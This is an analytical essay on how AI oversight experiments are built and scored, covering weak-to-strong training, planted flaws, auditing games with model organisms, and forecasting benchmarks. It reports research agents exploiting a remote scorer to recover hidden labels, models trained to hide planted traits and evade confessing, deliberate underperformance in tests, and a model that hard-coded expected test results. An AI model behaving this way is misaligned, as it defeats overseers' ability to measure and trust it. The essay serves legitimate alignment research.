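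The other difference is that people can do most of these tasks, so GPT-4's training data probably included similar questions and answers from the internet. The weak labels may therefore have drawn out answers that people had already written down. No text contains superhuman answers, and knowledge that a model has picked up by other means may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels, and recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap. So the effect does not require answers in the training data, at least for recognising images, but such answers may still account for much of the effect on language tasks. Both differences would make today's results look better than they should.

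### Three scores that nobody can compute

All three numbers in the PGR formula are accuracies, and measuring accuracy requires correct answers. The ceiling requires them twice, first to train a model and then to score it. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that the labels would not be available in the setting they care about.

Suppose human reviewers label safety arguments as sound or unsound, and a developer trains a model on their labels. The weak score is how often the reviewers are right, the student's score is how often the trained model is right, and the ceiling is how often the model would be right if it had been trained on correct labels. The developer knows none of these scores for arguments that nobody can evaluate.

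The developer can still measure how often the model and the reviewers disagree, but that rate alone doesn't show which of them is more accurate. Suppose the reviewers judge 60 of 100 arguments correctly, and the developer sees that the model gives a different verdict on 20. If the model is right about 16 of those 20, it judges 72 correctly, as in the example above. If it is right about only 4, it judges 48 correctly, which is worse than the reviewers, and the PGR is −0.6.

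PGR is also useful only when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is large enough. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its results because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored nearly perfectly. A narrow gap also makes PGR unstable. If the ceiling in the example were 62% instead of 80%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5. An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing another dataset, but needs labels to measure the gap.

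### Nine agents and a remote scorer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. They gave each of nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 an isolated workspace, access to a shared forum, and a loose suggestion of where to start. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

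The team hid the answers by removing all the correct labels, for both the training and the test data, from the agents' workspaces. To find out how well a method worked, an agent had to send the student's predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the labels and returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours of working time and about $18,000 of computing and model access. By this measure, a student that never saw a correct label did almost as well as one trained only on correct labels. The agents also exploited the scorer and recovered some of the hidden labels, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

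Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on maths and coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

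The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that the team used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and identify it as a method that had scored 0.78. So the method behind the 0.97 score may never have been tested on a production model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production", which is rather strong wording for a single trial of one method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, and they had not yet tried richer ways.

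Whatever the reason, they could tell that the method had not carried over because they also had labels for the production data. The same goes for coding. Suppose they had taken the weaker of the two methods directly from chat replies to a task without labels. They would have had a high score on the chat data, a plausible account of why the method works, and a model that might well have become worse. Some warning signs did not depend on labels. For instance, the model's outputs at production scale showed that its preferences between replies were too weak for the method to correct many labels. But they needed labels to show that the gain was close to zero, and without them a team under pressure could easily have explained the weak preferences away.

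### What the experimenter does with the key

An agent with no labels in its workspace was still not in the position of someone for whom no labels exist, because each PGR the server returned carried some information about the labels, and the agents used it to decide what to do next. Wen and colleagues accept that their test set was in effect a *validation set*, which is data used to choose between methods rather than to test the chosen one. Human researchers use held-out labels in the same way, usually more slowly. Labels can affect a result in at least five ways without the overseer or the student ever seeing one.

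The most familiar case is choosing among methods. Suppose a team tries twenty equally good methods, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest score will be 3.7 points too high. Testing on a fresh set of labelled questions corrects this, because luck on the old questions does not carry over to the new ones. But if some of the methods really are better, the labels have also helped the team find one, and fresh questions do not correct for that help. The method will do well on them too, and its score will be accurate, but a team without labels would not have found it in this way.

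In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well prompts can be chosen with very few labels. Language models of the time could answer questions after seeing a few examples, but their accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and researchers had been using many labelled examples to find good wordings. Perez and colleagues chose between about a dozen prompts for each type of question using only five labelled examples. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best prompt, and the choice closed just 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest version of GPT-3, they found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% by chance, and the chosen prompt was occasionally far worse than one picked at random. Today's models are much less sensitive to wording, but the difficulty of choosing without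 labels does not depend on that sensitivity. Perez and colleagues also had five correct answers to use, while an overseer on the target problem may have none and would then have to choose a method based on its record on other tasks or a good argument that it should work.

Tuning can also use the hidden answers, though less obviously. Most methods have settings, such as how large a step to take at each update, and someone has to pick them. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) looked at methods for training language models on cheap, unreliable labels. It found that many of them, though meant to do without correct answers, used a substantial number of clean labels to pick their settings. Simply training a model on those clean labels worked better than all the sophisticated methods in almost every case.

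Burns and colleagues limited this problem by tuning their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets. Wen and colleagues allowed tuning when they moved the agents' methods to maths and coding, so labels on the new tasks may have contributed to the scores of 0.94 and 0.47. Without an answer key, one would have to fix the settings in advance or copy them from a task that has labels, and copied settings can be wrong for the new task. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compares the models that look best on validation data with those that turn out best in deployment. On the Hydrophobic Core dataset, the best models in deployment typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of those selected by validation. The molecular data in the same study showed no comparable mismatch, but nobody could have told the two cases apart without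 labels from deployment.

The third route is the decision about when to stop training. A student tends to learn the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later, so its true accuracy can rise and then fall while its agreement with the weak labels keeps improving. Burns and colleagues saw this happen within the first pass through the data when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When they stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the correct labels, the PGR on the language datasets was 15 percentage points higher than with training to the end, and 10 higher than with stopping according to the weak labels. On reward modelling the gain was about 5 points. They call this cheating and say it is not a valid method. In their main language experiments they used the weak labels to decide when to stop, as did EleutherAI.

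It is therefore possible to stop training without an answer key, either by using the weak labels or after a fixed time, but both methods probably give up some accuracy. How much they give up depends on the setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for a simplified model that a student can overtake its supervisor if training stops early enough, and also that early stopping is not necessary there. It would help if studies reported how much accuracy they gain by using the true labels to decide when to stop. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), an audit of methods for finding anomalies in networks, reports this as the "oracle bonus", the gain from stopping where performance is best on the test labels instead of the validation labels. The audit then splits one method's lead over a simpler version into the part that remains when the stopping rule doesn't use the test labels and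 the part that disappears. Burns and colleagues' 10 points are in effect an oracle bonus for weak-to-strong training, with weak labels in place of validation labels, and other oversight experiments could publish the same figure with little extra work.

Experimenters also use labels to choose the task before the experiment begins. Weak-to-strong training can only work if the student has some ability that its supervisor lacks. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large and the weak one did better than chance. Bowman and colleagues needed questions on which the chatbot knew things that the participants did not, and removing two participants served the same purpose. These choices are sensible, since we learn little from a test of oversight if the model has no ability that its supervisor lacks. But they mean that every published PGR comes from a task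 on which somebody had already confirmed that the strong model could do well.

If a model approves a safety argument that its reviewers rejected, it may have understood something they missed, or it may be no better than they are at this kind of judgment. Which of these is true is one of the things people most want to know on the target problem. An overseer would have to infer the model's competence from similar tasks with known answers, and the coding result shows how that can fail. Someone who had only seen the student judge chat replies and maths would have expected it to do reasonably well on code.

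Finally, labels let researchers detect when an apparent success is false. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the stories, the vote was that confident 89 times and right 88% of the time. Participants' confidence on MMLU had risen from 54% to 80% once they had the chatbot, and some of them accepted false claims because the chatbot made them fluently. Without the answer key, researchers would naturally have concluded that the group was nearly always right when it was sure.

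Wen and colleagues similarly depended on labels to check whether a high PGR meant that a method was good. The alternative is to inspect the method itself and ask why it should work. They report that this is still manageable, because the agents' ideas are understandable and take far less time to verify than to invent. That supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation. However, none of them had predicted how the agents would exploit the scorer, and they expect that ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear if agents optimise only the outcome.

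### The overseer's position and the experimenter's

In all five routes, the experimenter uses the labels, and the overseer may know nothing about it. Hiding the labels can therefore put the overseer in the same position as an overseer of superhuman systems. In a stricter version of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where participants never learned the correct answers, they would have to decide what to believe and when to stop asking, just as they would if no answers existed. But the experimenter could still use the labels to find out which technique worked and discard the rest, whereas on the target problem the experimenter has no labels either.

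The two loops in the sandwiching design show fairly precisely how hiding the answers differs from having none. A careful experiment can reproduce the inner loop, which contains the overseer, but the outer loop contains the experts and has no counterpart on tasks beyond every expert. For this reason, Bowman and colleagues aim for a technique that works in the inner loop the first time. Reaching that goal on a proxy task is real evidence, but the number of outer-loop rounds that came before it also matters, and a headline accuracy or PGR does not include that number.

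One can object that engineers always develop with more information than they will have later. A drug company compares many compounds in trials, and a doctor then prescribes the one that worked without running another trial on each patient. Perhaps the outer loop is likewise needed only during development. This is right in principle, and it is the best reason to run such experiments, but it depends on whether methods chosen with labels keep working where there are none. The April 2026 study tested this on a small scale, using tasks where somebody could check the answers. The methods kept working in maths, partly in coding, and not noticeably at production scale. Doctors also get feedback that the overseer lacks, because patients who do not recover come back.

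### A key that is opened once

Much of the leakage comes from using the answer key repeatedly, so an obvious remedy is to seal it. The experimenter writes down the method, its settings, the stopping rule and the standard for success, and only then scores the result, once, accepting it even if the method fails. Nothing done before scoring can depend on the sealed labels, so the experimenter has to make the same kinds of decisions as on the target problem.

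Burns and colleagues did part of this. They compared methods against correct labels while developing them, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process. Their results for GPT-4 on those datasets therefore test whether methods developed on small models and familiar tasks carry over to a larger model and new tasks. A developer would have to take a similar step on the target problem, so these results are more informative than the same scores would be on data used during development.

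Chen and colleagues show how quickly a hidden benchmark can stop being a clean test. To decide which of the leading methods to test further, they took the one with the best score on the benchmark they had hidden from the agents. As they acknowledge, this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. They kept an automated audit of the model's behaviour for the final test and didn't use it to select anything. On that audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. Getting one clean result therefore took three layers of tests, and a team that wanted to improve the methods afterwards would need a fourth.

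Hiding the answers from every team also doesn't stop useless methods from passing by luck when many teams take the test. Suppose twenty groups have useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing a sealed test. On average one will pass, and if the others don't publish, readers will see a single success with no flaw in its procedure. The field could readily prevent most of this by registering experiments in advance and reporting the failures.

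Sealing the answer key does not change which tasks can be in the experiment. Someone must have the key before sealing it, so every sealed test uses questions that people can answer by some means. The experimenter will normally have checked that the strong model can also do the task, or will find out whether it can when the key is unsealed. Mistakes that all experts share are also in the sealed key and count as correct answers.

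On the target problem, there is also no later point when the developer can check the result against hidden answers. If a procedure passes nine out of ten tests with hidden answers, a developer has some reason to trust it on an eleventh task of the same kind, and considerably more reason than if it had won a contest on labels it had been scored against hundreds of times. But the developer still has to decide whether the safety argument for the next model is a task of the same kind, and may never learn whether the procedure failed on it.

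## Answers known because the experimenter planted them

An experimenter can plant a flaw in a document without being able to grade the whole document, whereas a sealed answer key requires someone who can answer the questions. For example, there may be nobody who can say whether a long safety argument that draws on ten papers is sound. An experimenter who deletes the paragraph on whether those papers share an assumption still knows that the argument now has at least one serious gap, and can test whether an overseer notices it.

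Leike told his audience in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if they remembered one idea from the talk, it should be this one. He called it a randomised controlled trial with perturbed answers, and credited it to a colleague whose name the transcript garbles, probably William Saunders. The trial works as follows:

1. Take a real question and a model's answer to it, such as an exchange that someone had with ChatGPT.
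2. Change the answer so that it becomes worse. One could also repair a fault, but causing one is usually much easier.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the altered answer, chosen at random, and never both.
4. Let some evaluators work alone and give others an AI assistant.
5. Ask which version they have or, more precisely, whether they can find the flaw.
6. Compare the success rates with and without the assistant.

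Either people or models can write the flaws. Leike's reason for using models was that the flaws have to be subtle enough that people have trouble finding them. If people write the flaws, the experimenter can throw out every flaw that other people spot. This makes the test harder, but it probably also makes an assistant look more useful than it would on flaws in general, because the remaining flaws are ones that unaided people tend to miss.

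Leike considered sandwiching less general than this trial, because sandwiching only works on tasks where there are experts we can trust. Someone who plants a flaw only has to understand the part they change.

### What the experimenter knows

The experimenter knows that the altered answer is worse than the original, but not whether the original is good. Any unknown faults in the original are also in the altered version, along with the planted one. If an evaluator reports a mistake in the original, the mistake may be real, so the experimenter can't simply count the report as a false alarm. If an evaluator reports five faults in the altered version and one is the planted fault, the experimenter can give credit for that one but can't tell whether the other four are real.

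The originals are still useful as a control, because without them an evaluator who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Suppose 45 out of 100 evaluators object to the altered passage, and 15 out of 100 others object to the same passage in the original. The alteration accounts for about 30 of the 45 objections, and the other 15 evaluators would probably have objected anyway.

The experimenter also has to check that the edit made the document worse, since it might have replaced one wrong figure with another or removed a sentence that contributed nothing. In the safety argument, the experimenter can easily be sure that a new arithmetic mistake is a flaw. It is harder to be sure that a changed judgment about how much weight to give ten papers is worse than the old one, because experts may disagree about the right weight. Planted flaws are therefore most useful when a correct standard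 exists and the document is too long or difficult for anyone to check in full, and much less useful when people disagree about the standard.

### Misleading summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already run an experiment like this at OpenAI. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to write critiques of such summaries. People then looked for faults in the summaries. In half of the conditions, they also saw eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries. Human writers wrote the rest, sometimes doing their best and sometimes trying to include a flaw that was hard to detect.

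People who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. On the model's own summaries, they criticised something in 78% of cases instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This does not show that they had become better judges, because someone who reads eight confident critiques may accept several that are wrong, which would also raise the number of complaints.

The misleading summaries helped separate these explanations. The writers recorded the flaw they had planted in each summary and later checked whether other people had found it. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the two groups as independent. That is reasonable evidence that the critiques helped, although people who had them still missed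 more than half of the planted flaws.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without it, so the extra critiques were about as accurate as the usual ones. These acceptance rates depend on a judge who can assess every critique, which is possible for a paragraph about a short story but not for the safety argument. Measuring the 45% detection rate requires only a record of what each writer planted and someone to recognise a match. The models of 2022 were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have used much the same design.

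### Finding the change instead of the flaw

At the talk, an audience member objected that an evaluator might detect that the text had changed without understanding what was wrong with it. An edit can disturb the style or the flow of the reasoning, and a harmless edit might do so just as much as a harmful one. Leike agreed and said that the flaws should ideally come from a natural distribution, that removing such clues could be quite difficult, and that nobody knew how much they would matter in practice. He added that using an AI assistant to write the flaws makes the problem worse. A similar model may recognise the kind of text that models produce when asked for a flaw.

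Asking evaluators to name the flaw reduces this problem, because a vague sense that a paragraph is odd is not enough. An experimenter could also add a third version of each answer, with a harmless edit of similar size. If evaluators object to the harmless edits as often as to the harmful ones, they are detecting the editing. But an evaluator who notices an odd sentence still knows where to look, and may find a flaw they would otherwise have missed.

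Another listener asked whether the flaws planted in the summary experiment were less subtle than the faults in the model's own summaries. Leike acknowledged that people may plant flaws that are not hard to find. This problem differs from the telltale edit because a flaw that looks natural can still be too easy to find, and the success rate on easy flaws overstates how often difficult ones would be found.

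One response is to have a stronger model plant the flaws. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked how strong that model should be, Leike answered that it should be as strong as the assistant that helps the evaluator. The assistant should then be able to understand the flaw, since it might have produced a similar one itself, and the trial tests whether it will point the flaw out. But Leike noted that this familiarity could also make the flaw look unnatural to the assistant. Researchers also learn little from such flaws about mistakes that the model would not recognise as mistakes. For example, if every model wrongly treats ten papers as independent, no model is likely to plant that error on purpose.

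### Errors in scientific papers

Recent studies have planted errors in whole research papers, mostly to test AI reviewers working alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

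The score of 71 partly reflects how hard Litvak made the errors. His first set was so basic that the models found them immediately. He needed several attempts, and had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, before he could use the benchmark to tell the systems apart. That is a sensible way to compare reviewers, but the percentage alone doesn't measure how many errors AI reviewers find in published papers, since different errors would have given a different percentage.

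*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The close match with Litvak's result might well be because both teams adjusted their errors to be challenging but not impossible.

Planted errors in these studies also reveal little about false alarms. A reviewer that objects to everything would do well on the planted errors but be useless in practice. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. At most a small fraction of them concerned the 71 errors it caught, and he did not check whether the rest were right. More successful systems generally made more comments. Nguyen and colleagues also released their system to the public, and users complained most often about false positives and trivial points.

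*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with part of this problem by giving the systems a clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors. It spreads twelve errors over the three copies so that each is closer to a typical paper. The clean copy may still contain errors that the experimenters didn't plant, so a complaint about it may be correct. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, tries instead to avoid artefacts that would make the errors trivial to find. Neither precaution shows that the planted errors resemble those that scientists make by accident, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* warns that its set may not reflect how often natural errors of each kind occur.

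### Models with a hidden trait

Researchers can also plant a flaw in an entire model by training it to have a bad trait, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals that biologists study. In an *auditing game*, investigators examine the model and try to identify the trait without being told what it is.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Its model had a hidden aim of doing whatever the reward models used in training would rate highly, and three of the four teams of investigators discovered it. In another 2025 game, some models deliberately underperformed in tests, and investigators who could only chat with the models could not tell which ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that games like these need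 human investigators, who are scarce, and that nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start each game without remembering the last one. They planted 14 traits in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, including a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to make up citations on AI safety. They planted each trait in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned their trait from example conversations, and half from documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. The models readily confessed at first. The team then trained some to imitate evasive replies and others to do so while also being penalised for confessing, which worked better.

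The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted trait. Averaged across the tools the team gave it, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 traits, so the difference came from how researchers had planted them. The easiest models learned the traits from documents and were trained only to imitate evasive replies, while the hardest learned them from conversations and were penalized for confessing.

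The planting method also affected which tools seemed useful. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations across all the models. The best tool, which made the target continue raw text, raised this to 58.0%, mostly because it worked well on models trained on documents. On the hardest group of models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and no tool improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested only the easiest models would therefore have recommended tools that offer little or no improvement over chat on the hardest ones.

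Some of the successes seem to come from detecting an edit, in this case to the whole model. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the trait in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The clue came from the examples used to plant the trait. A bias that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not leave such a concentrated set of examples to recover.

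Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar effect inside the models. They compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on only the first few tokens of unrelated text. The differences showed what the additional training had been about. An agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only ask questions, and specific details over 30 times better. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed these traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended trait less well. Minder and colleagues could not rule out traces they had not looked for.

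Planted traits can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models to hide their traits, because the models would otherwise have admitted everything. Many natural faults in current models, such as flattery, are easy to see. Both groups in the experiment are therefore artificial, and the researchers say they don't know which type best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

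### Auditing scores as a measure of progress

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that games like these could give alignment research a numerical measure of progress that most of the field accepts. People who work on faster software or better training algorithms already have such measures. Alignment researchers often cannot say what result would show that their method works, so they argue about it or defer to a few prominent people. Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of models.

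Planted traits are important to this plan because they help to measure how much an auditor misses. Two ratios describe an auditor's performance:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults present

If a model has eight faults and an auditor reports five, of which four are real, the auditor's precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Precision can be calculated by checking the five reports, but calculating recall requires knowing about all eight faults, including the four the auditor missed. Nobody has a complete list of faults for an ordinary model. Marks points out that the experimenter does have one for a model organism, and so can test whether the auditor finds everything as well as whether its findings are real.

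Litvak says almost the opposite about precision, writing that planted errors make recall measurable but that experts must still check each comment to measure precision. The two positions are compatible. If an auditor's reports are simple enough, they can be checked on either kind of test, so planting flaws isn't what makes checking possible. Planting also makes recall measurable only for the planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still have unwanted habits from before the planting, so an agent can report a real problem and receive no credit for it. Their scoring also ignores precision, since nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right.

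Marks is cautious about his own proposal. He thinks it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress in auditing came from model organisms, because researchers might develop techniques that work much less well on real models. He wants test sets with natural faults too, such as ones users discovered after a model's release. He also lists problems with the model from the 2025 game. It was trained on documents that more or less stated its aim, so an investigator who found one would have most of the answer. The unusual training also made it less coherent than a model a company would release. It took 8 to 12 person-months to make, although Marks thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3.

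He also remarks that an audit is usually trivial for someone who knows roughly what to look for. Testing a suspicion that a model sabotages its successor's training, for example, is fairly easy, and most of the work is in thinking of the possibility. The experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues support this. One of their models cheated on impossible coding tasks by writing the expected test results into its program. A tool showed the agent signs connected with competitive programming, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

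Because hypotheses are so valuable, small leaks of the answer can inflate a score. A researcher who knows that the test set contains a saboteur might unintentionally write instructions that steer the agent towards looking for sabotage. Marks says that his team had only one model for open-ended audits and used it both to develop their agents and to test them, which he calls "a massive no-no". A published list of traits causes a similar problem, since later auditors can go through the list and get no practice at thinking of faults that are not on it.

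### Whether a score can guide the field

The strongest disagreement in the comments came from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great science produces new concepts that can't be compared with the old ones on a single scale, and that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. He thought predicting which open questions in biology Darwin's theory would answer was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He also thought a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people, and he wanted junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising someone else's proxy.

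Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who showed theirs by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric, not metrics in general. He also thought that Ngo's argument applied to any concrete problem set in advance, scored or not, and that Ngo had given no reason why auditing games were a bad one.

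Marks is right that a general argument about science does not show that this metric is bad. But Ngo's argument has more force against planted traits than against most concrete problems. An experimenter has to describe a trait before planting it, so an auditor can only score by finding problems that somebody can already describe. By contrast, nobody had to know the size of the physicists' explosion beforehand, because nature determined it. A new theory of how models form goals might reveal a kind of fault that no test set includes, but an auditor who used the theory would not score any higher on the existing tests.

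Two other commenters raised specific objections, as Marks had asked. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from the cases he worries about most. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so simply provoking them works well, but he does not expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. Fabien Roger thought that most of the value lies in building good model organisms. He expected a given technique to succeed on a given model nearly always or almost never, so he cared little whether a tool raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues partly support this expectation. The agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 investigations without extra tools and in 15 of 16 with the best tools.

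Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would hesitate to conclude that a new model was aligned because it passed an audit, even if that audit had found the planted problem every time. A planted trait does not change in response to the audit, but a capable system that works against its auditors may exploit whatever they fail to measure.

### What finding 18 out of 20 shows

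Suppose a set of models contains 20 planted traits and an auditor finds 18 of them, a recall of 90%. Because 20 is a small sample, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Planting more traits would narrow the interval, but the interval would still describe recall only for planted traits.

Now the same auditor examines a model that nobody has tampered with and finds nine faults, all of them real. The developer wants to know how many are left. If the auditor finds a share r of natural faults, then roughly

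total faults = faults found / r

With r = 0.9, the model has ten faults and the auditor missed one. But the figure of 0.9 comes from planted traits, and the developer can use it here only if natural faults are equally easy to find. Other values of r fit the same observations:

| Share of natural faults the auditor finds | Total faults in the model | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
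| 30% | 30 | 21 |

In every row, the auditor found 18 of the 20 planted traits and nine natural faults, so the data fit every row equally well. Recall on planted traits isn't an upper limit on recall for natural faults either, because natural faults may be easier to find than traits a model was trained to conceal. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in *AuditBench* shows how far recall can move when only the method of planting changes, and natural faults differ from planted ones in more ways than that.

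One could try to correct for the difference by sorting faults into types. Suppose 16 of the planted traits were of an obvious type and the auditor found them all, while four were subtle and it found two. If three-quarters of natural faults are subtle, the expected recall is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

This is a better estimate than 90%, but it assumes that natural and planted errors of the same type are equally easy to find, and that someone knows how common each type is. Litvak considers estimating how common each type is from the reviewers' own findings. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type that they find would count as ten. He says the method breaks down for any type that no system can catch, because there are no findings to multiply. Every system missed seven of the errors he planted, and he knows about these only because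 he planted them.

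## Answers that arrive after the judgement

In the tests described so far, somebody knew the answer, or at least where the planted flaw was, before the overseer gave a judgement. An experimenter can instead ask about something that nobody knows yet, record the overseer's judgement, and score it when the answer arrives. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about misaligned models suggested that much of what seems hard to check now will be easier to check later. Nobody can tell whether a strategic memo is any good when a model writes it, but six months later some of its predictions have come true or failed, and judging it is much easier. A good plan can still fail through bad luck, so one memo proves little, but a developer who scores judgements of hundreds of memos could learn which judges to trust.

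According to step 2 of the argument that a scorable task cannot be an unevaluable one, whoever scores the proxy task can tell right outputs from wrong ones. With a delayed answer, they can do this on the day of scoring but not on the day of the judgement, when the overseer does all their work. On that day, the experimenter and the specialists cannot supply the answer either, so the proxy task has the feature that step 5 rules out.

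The delay also removes most of the leakage from the experimenter to the overseer. A team can't pick a method, tune its settings or stop training at the best moment using labels that don't exist yet. Some leakage returns when the first answers arrive, because the team will use them to improve the method before the next round. But this is less artificial than using the answers to current questions, because a developer facing the target problem could also learn from past questions that have resolved. The drawback is that the team can't check beforehand that the model is able to do the task, so it may wait a year and then find that every method failed.

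### Forecasts

Some forecasting tests already work this way. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that are still unresolved when a model submits its forecasts, so there is no answer to leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this approach the gold standard. The answer depends on later events, and somebody records it by applying the question's written criteria. This is very reliable for a question about a published inflation figure, but less so when a question's wording is ambiguous, because whoever resolves it then has to make a judgement.

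The wait can last months or years, and by then developers may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which they ask about an outcome they already know and give the model only information from before the event. They no longer have to wait for the answer and only have to hide it from the model, but the fact that it is already known can reveal what it is. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller could only know the answer already if it was yes. Similarly, an experimenter in 2025 might ask a model to forecast, from the standpoint of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the year of the test can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published question set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial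 for this kind of reason.

Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because today's search engine ranks old pages by what later became important. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) aims to combine immediate scoring with open-ended research. It introduces 287 backtest questions for which an agent can search both an archive and the live web, limited to material from before the forecast date. Its success depends largely on that limit, which is hard to enforce on web pages that people keep editing.

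Even a live test can reward a lucky guess over honest uncertainty. Suppose that in 2023, when either party seems equally likely to win the next American presidential election, an experimenter asks a hundred questions about politics in 2025. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers everything accordingly has about a 50% chance of beating one who was honest about the uncertainty. Because the hundred answers mostly depend on one event, they provide much less evidence about a forecaster's skill than a hundred unrelated answers would. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events for a related reason, since anyone judging a safety argument has to combine papers that might all fail together.

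### Research that finished after the training data ended

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a source closer to the target problem, namely research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ended. These projects involve difficult judgements about which idea to pursue and what a result means, and researchers now know how they turned out. An experimenter could give an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from such a project and compare the agent's next steps with the original team's. More projects would be suitable for weaker, older models, because more research has come out since their training.

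The experimenter can look up the answer in the finished paper, and only the model has to predict it. The test therefore depends on keeping an existing answer hidden from the model, and that answer can leak in all the usual ways. It also depends on the training cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues describe as "more of a guideline than a guarantee". They recommend leaving a margin of a few months, or counting only results that appeared after the model's release.

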